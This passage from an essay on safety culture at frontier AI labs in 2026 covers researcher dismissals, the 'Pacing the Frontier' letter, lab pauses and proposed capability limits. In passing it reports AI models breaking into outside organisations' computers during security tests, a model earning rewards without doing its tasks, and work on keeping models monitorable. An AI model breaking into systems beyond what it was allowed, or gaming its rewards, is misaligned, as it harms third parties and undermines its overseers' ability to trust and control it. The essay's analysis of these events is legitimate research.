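- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He argues that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
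- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

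They also deny leaking a story to *The Information* about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work on the problem.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. The researchers have given more detail than OpenAI has, but people who have lost their jobs have reason to present their conduct well, and an employer may have legal or security reasons for saying little. Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make an investigation work, and the company can still enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

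The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. So far that has not happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups. The three also feared that colleagues would stop speaking freely, which is harder to check because nobody records what people choose not to say. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

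### How contracts and dismissal prevent disclosure

The exit agreements mainly put pressure on people who wanted to keep their shares, but the threat of dismissal affects nearly everyone. Curious researchers would lose access to models and computers that no university can match, and ambitious ones would lose the chance to publish the next result. Those who care mostly about safety would lose their influence inside the company, which is often why they took the job.

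Dismissed researchers also lose access to evidence. They can describe the hazards they knew about when they left, but they cannot learn about new ones or prove a suspicion with documents. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, remaining employees who do not know which conversations broke the policy may avoid legitimate ones with outside evaluators. Clear written rules, which the three researchers asked for, would reduce this effect.

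Since January 2026, California law has protected certain employees of frontier labs who report catastrophic risks to officials or to people with authority inside the company. It may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR.

### The limits of a single case

Between 2015 and 2026 OpenAI became richer and more secretive, but its models also became more capable. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, while the systems of 2026 could break into servers, so OpenAI had a much better safety reason to keep their details private. It had also predicted in 2018, before it had investors, that it would publish less. Greater secrecy about models is therefore weak evidence that money changed its conduct. The exit agreements are stronger evidence, because more capable AI gives a company no safety reason to forbid departing employees from criticizing it.

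OpenAI's staff also changed. The company had about 100 employees in early 2019, and most of those who signed the 2023 letter had joined later, when OpenAI could offer valuable shares and the largest computers. Some of the employees who cared most about safety had left by then, including several who founded Anthropic in 2021. If the average employee became less willing to pause, this could be because individuals changed their minds or because different people applied.

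Critics who resign or lose their jobs are easier to find than employees who raised a concern and got what they wanted. The public record may therefore make OpenAI look worse than it was, though it would also leave out anyone who stayed silent to keep their shares.

Rivals would have put pressure on OpenAI even if it had remained a nonprofit, since it would still have needed computers, staff and a place at the front of the field. A fair test of the change's effect would require a nonprofit laboratory with equally capable models. None exists, probably because such models are so expensive to build, which is the reason OpenAI gave for taking investors in 2019.

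## Calls to slow down at frontier labs in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. By then many people at the labs expected AI systems to take over much of AI research soon, and feared that progress would become too fast to control. They stood to lose money and interesting work if AI development slowed, so their actions are useful evidence of how people with large stakes behave when they think the risk is high.

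### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July employees of rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need a way to buy time, but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

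The signers were not asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

This cautious request attracted people who disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping" but thought that coordination could make an enormous difference. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and wanted it to say that society might need to stop before automated research got out of control. In *Frontier Lab Employee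 Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. If so, many signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but would not have asked for one.

Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now he "kind of wish[es] it was harder". For many researchers, finding such improvements is the best part of the job. Penington's enthusiasm evidently did not keep him from seeing the danger, though it is much easier to wish for fewer discoveries than to stop looking for them.

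### Who signed

The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that there were 1,324 by 2 August.

On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers from each of three employers with that employer's staff count on LinkedIn. The figures below come from thezvi's post.

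| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn totals leave out staff without profiles and include former staff who have not updated theirs. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if the name also appeared in their job title or comment. The Google total probably covers only DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs far more than 10,000 people. However, at least one signer worked for Google Cloud.

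The percentages are also a poor measure of the share of researchers who signed, because many signers had other jobs. They included a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. The staff totals include such people too. If a third of Anthropic's staff were researchers and all 546 signers were among them, about 29% of its researchers would have signed, three times the published share. Some signers were not researchers, so even if researchers were a third of the staff, the share who signed would be below 29%.

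Recruiting was also uneven. thezvi thought the effort had concentrated on senior people. Someone who had not signed by the first evening might not have heard of the letter, so a missing signature did not necessarily mean a refusal.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably too wide to be explained by bad data alone. People who worry about safety have had reason to join Anthropic ever since some of them left OpenAI to found it. Anthropic's staff had also seen their chief executive sign, and the count doesn't show whether they signed out of conviction or to fit in.

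### What signing cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer. They kept their pay, projects and chance of making the next discovery, all of which they might have lost by stopping work. What they stood to lose by signing, the right-hand side of the opening section's decision rule, was close to zero. Still, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, so some may have expected trouble.

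Asking for tools to slow everyone down is also easier for researchers than slowing down themselves, because the sacrifice comes later, if at all. Governments would first have to agree on the tools, build them and decide to use them. A researcher who signed in July could reasonably expect to do the same work for another year or more.

OpenAI's staff acted together quickly in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless Altman returned. In 2026 about 3% of a much larger staff signed on the first day, and five days later the list of signatories from all companies had only about 1,300 names. Employees had much more at stake in 2023, so the comparison is unfair in some ways, but it suggests that they organise more readily to save their company than to prepare for slowing it down.

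### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies also stopped some of their own work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

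OpenAI announced its pauses in two posts. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was about a forthcoming model called Astra, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The last row of the table comes from *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

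| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations, from 23 July | "Briefly" for internal tests of unreleased models; external tests had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some was still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | A limited version returned "fairly quickly"; the rest resumed case by case |
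| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, from 7 August | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | Until 1 October |

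OpenAI's September pause may have lasted anywhere from eleven days to about four weeks, because sources disagree on when the incident that led to it happened. Reuters gives the date as 2 September, but other reports give 20 September.

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. She also reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping".

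OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing needed to run it. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. A delay to an important model could cost far more. But OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far and was at first available only to a limited set of organisations.

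The companies had good commercial reasons to stop these activities. A model that breaks into strangers' computers can bring its developer lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had already made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another. The flu researchers of 2012 had also paused partly to avoid outside control. The summer's pauses are therefore good evidence that labs will stop work that threatens them directly, but weaker evidence of what they would do if only the public were at risk.

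OpenAI also had a rule to follow. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, so the rule did not force them to act, but ignoring it would have been embarrassing. That spring, they had already dropped a more demanding promise to stop competing with a safer rival.

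Anthropic's earlier measures are better evidence of voluntary caution, because no public scandal prompted them. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had been earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the tasks and scoring used in its reinforcement learning, and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. But these measures mostly served Anthropic's commercial interests too, because customers do not want a model that cheats, and a company that fails to protect its models may have them stolen.

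OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October, after cutting it off from the internet. Three weeks later, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI also had its own models attack the system, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The company decided for itself when the risk was low enough to resume, although it might have waited forever for a system with no weaknesses.

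### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep their risks under control. It removed this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). In its new policy, the company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

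The new policy still allowed a delay, but only if Anthropic thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk, which outsiders can check, whereas the old promise relied on the company to admit that it had lost control.

Critics replied that a safety promise means little if a company can withdraw it when rivals catch up. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed limits the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could let someone worse take the lead, and Anthropic was right to ask whether stopping would reduce the risk. But competition was already intense in 2023, and the promise had earned Anthropic credibility with worried researchers and customers, though the company kept it only until doing so seemed likely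 to be expensive.

Commercial interest and sincere concern would each have led Anthropic to drop its pledge to stop alone, so the decision does not show which mattered more. Its later conduct also fits either explanation. In June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios, and in August it said it wanted one "as soon as possible".

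### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, while working at Anthropic, and resigned in September. Colleagues publicly agreed with him but kept their jobs.

They may have been sincere even though they stayed. A safety researcher may reasonably think that leaving would remove a careful person and change nothing else, particularly at a company that can easily hire a replacement. Colleagues who agreed in public also took some risk, though probably a small one at a company whose chief executive had signed the letter. OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers that autumn may have made staff elsewhere more cautious. But pay, shares and fascinating work would also lead people to conclude that they should stay.

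Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of a willingness to give something up than a signature is. But it is one case, and a person with savings and other job offers can resign more easily than someone whose visa depends on the job. A conditional pledge like the one proposed in May would be a better way to find out how many of those who stayed would stop work if enough others did.

### Whether a lab can stop alone

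According to the letter's signers, competition makes it very hard for one lab to slow down by itself. They argue that the lab would lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals, and that slowing down would achieve nothing because the rivals would build the dangerous system anyway. American labs and officials also worry that a pause in the United States would give China the lead.

The summer's pauses show that the first claim is too strong if it covers all pauses. If a hypothetical lab is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same speed, a two-week pause would leave it 11 weeks ahead, but a 26-week pause would leave it 13 weeks behind. A leading lab can therefore pause briefly without losing its lead, and a company that stops only part of its work can do so for longer. OpenAI's return with Astra in September is consistent with this reasoning, although Semafor described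 the company as striving to regain the initiative in the race.

The second claim holds for only some dangers. When OpenAI stopped its own models from running in an insecure environment, it reduced the risk from those models whatever its rivals did. A similar step could not prevent the automation of AI research, because another lab could still automate it. The pauses addressed risks from the companies' own models, while the letter addressed the automation of AI research, so neither company's conduct contradicted its claim that it needed help with a longer slowdown.

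Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a lab would keep racing even if all its rivals stopped, and would break any agreement if it expected no penalty.

In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so, but that it would take international coordination. In a comment on the letter, Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, mentioned his support for being able to slow down. If other leaders feel the same way, the labs are in what game theorists call an assurance game: each would rather stop if the others do, and races only because it fears they won't.

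The difference affects what an agreement would need. Reliable checks might be enough in an assurance game, since no lab wants to be the only one racing, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties large enough to outweigh the profits from cheating. Hassabis's answer is only weak evidence of which game the labs are playing. He gave up nothing by saying so, as with signing a pledge that may never take effect, and a company's investors may want to race even if its chief executive does not.

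### Proposals for agreed limits

Pachocki told reporters in August that labs and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

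Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts unseen text. The formula is

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the average of −ln(p), and p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit would therefore be a floor that no lab's model could go below until its developer had met the safety conditions.

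Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs that could not improve their models' predictions would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. This weakness is serious because the summer's incidents had already shown how dangerous a model's skill at tasks could be.

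The disagreement about measurement may be sincere rather than an excuse not to slow down. Kaplan gave technical reasons and released data that OpenAI could use. But any single measure will restrict some companies more than others, depending on how they improve their models, and each company has reason to criticize the measure that restricts it most. Neither proposal had yet required anyone to stop any work.

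### Whether the leaders gain by calling for rules

Cynics see the calls for coordination as good business. When labs warn that AI may soon be too powerful to control, they also signal to investors that their product is powerful. Expensive rules could keep out smaller competitors, as in DNA synthesis, and the labs look responsible when they ask the government to act, even as they continue developing AI.

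Some evidence supports this reading. OpenAI helped write a letter that contained no requests of the company itself. Weeks after OpenAI's slowdown, Brockman ended the briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". The labs also already faced government restrictions on their releases, so they had reason to prefer rules they had helped design.

Other companies were worried about losing out. Four days before the letter appeared, a group led by Microsoft published another letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that 235 companies had signed it, and that they warned of weaker competition if a few companies controlled the most capable AI. Anthropic did not sign. It says it has never wanted to ban open-weight models, but it does want a crackdown on companies that train models on rivals' output at an industrial scale, which would protect its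 business. OpenAI later signed the Microsoft letter, so it is hard to argue that both labs were only trying to shut out open competitors.

The cynical reading explains the companies' endorsements better than it explains what individuals did. A publicity campaign would have gained little from 267 anonymous signers. Gao and others at OpenAI described the race in terms that a marketing department would be unlikely to choose. Many signers presumably own shares that could fall in value if AI development slowed, and Coxon gave up a job. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins and told the public about ones that two of the affected organisations had not noticed, though it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure had made such a search hard to avoid.

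The kind of rule also affects whether the leaders would profit. A licence that costs every developer $50 million would hurt a start-up far more than it would hurt OpenAI. A limit on how capable any model may be would hurt the leading labs more, because they would have to wait at the limit while others caught up, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the best model. Altman and Brockman proposed the second kind of rule. If they meant it, they were offering to give up part of OpenAI's advantage, but the company gives up nothing until its rivals accept.
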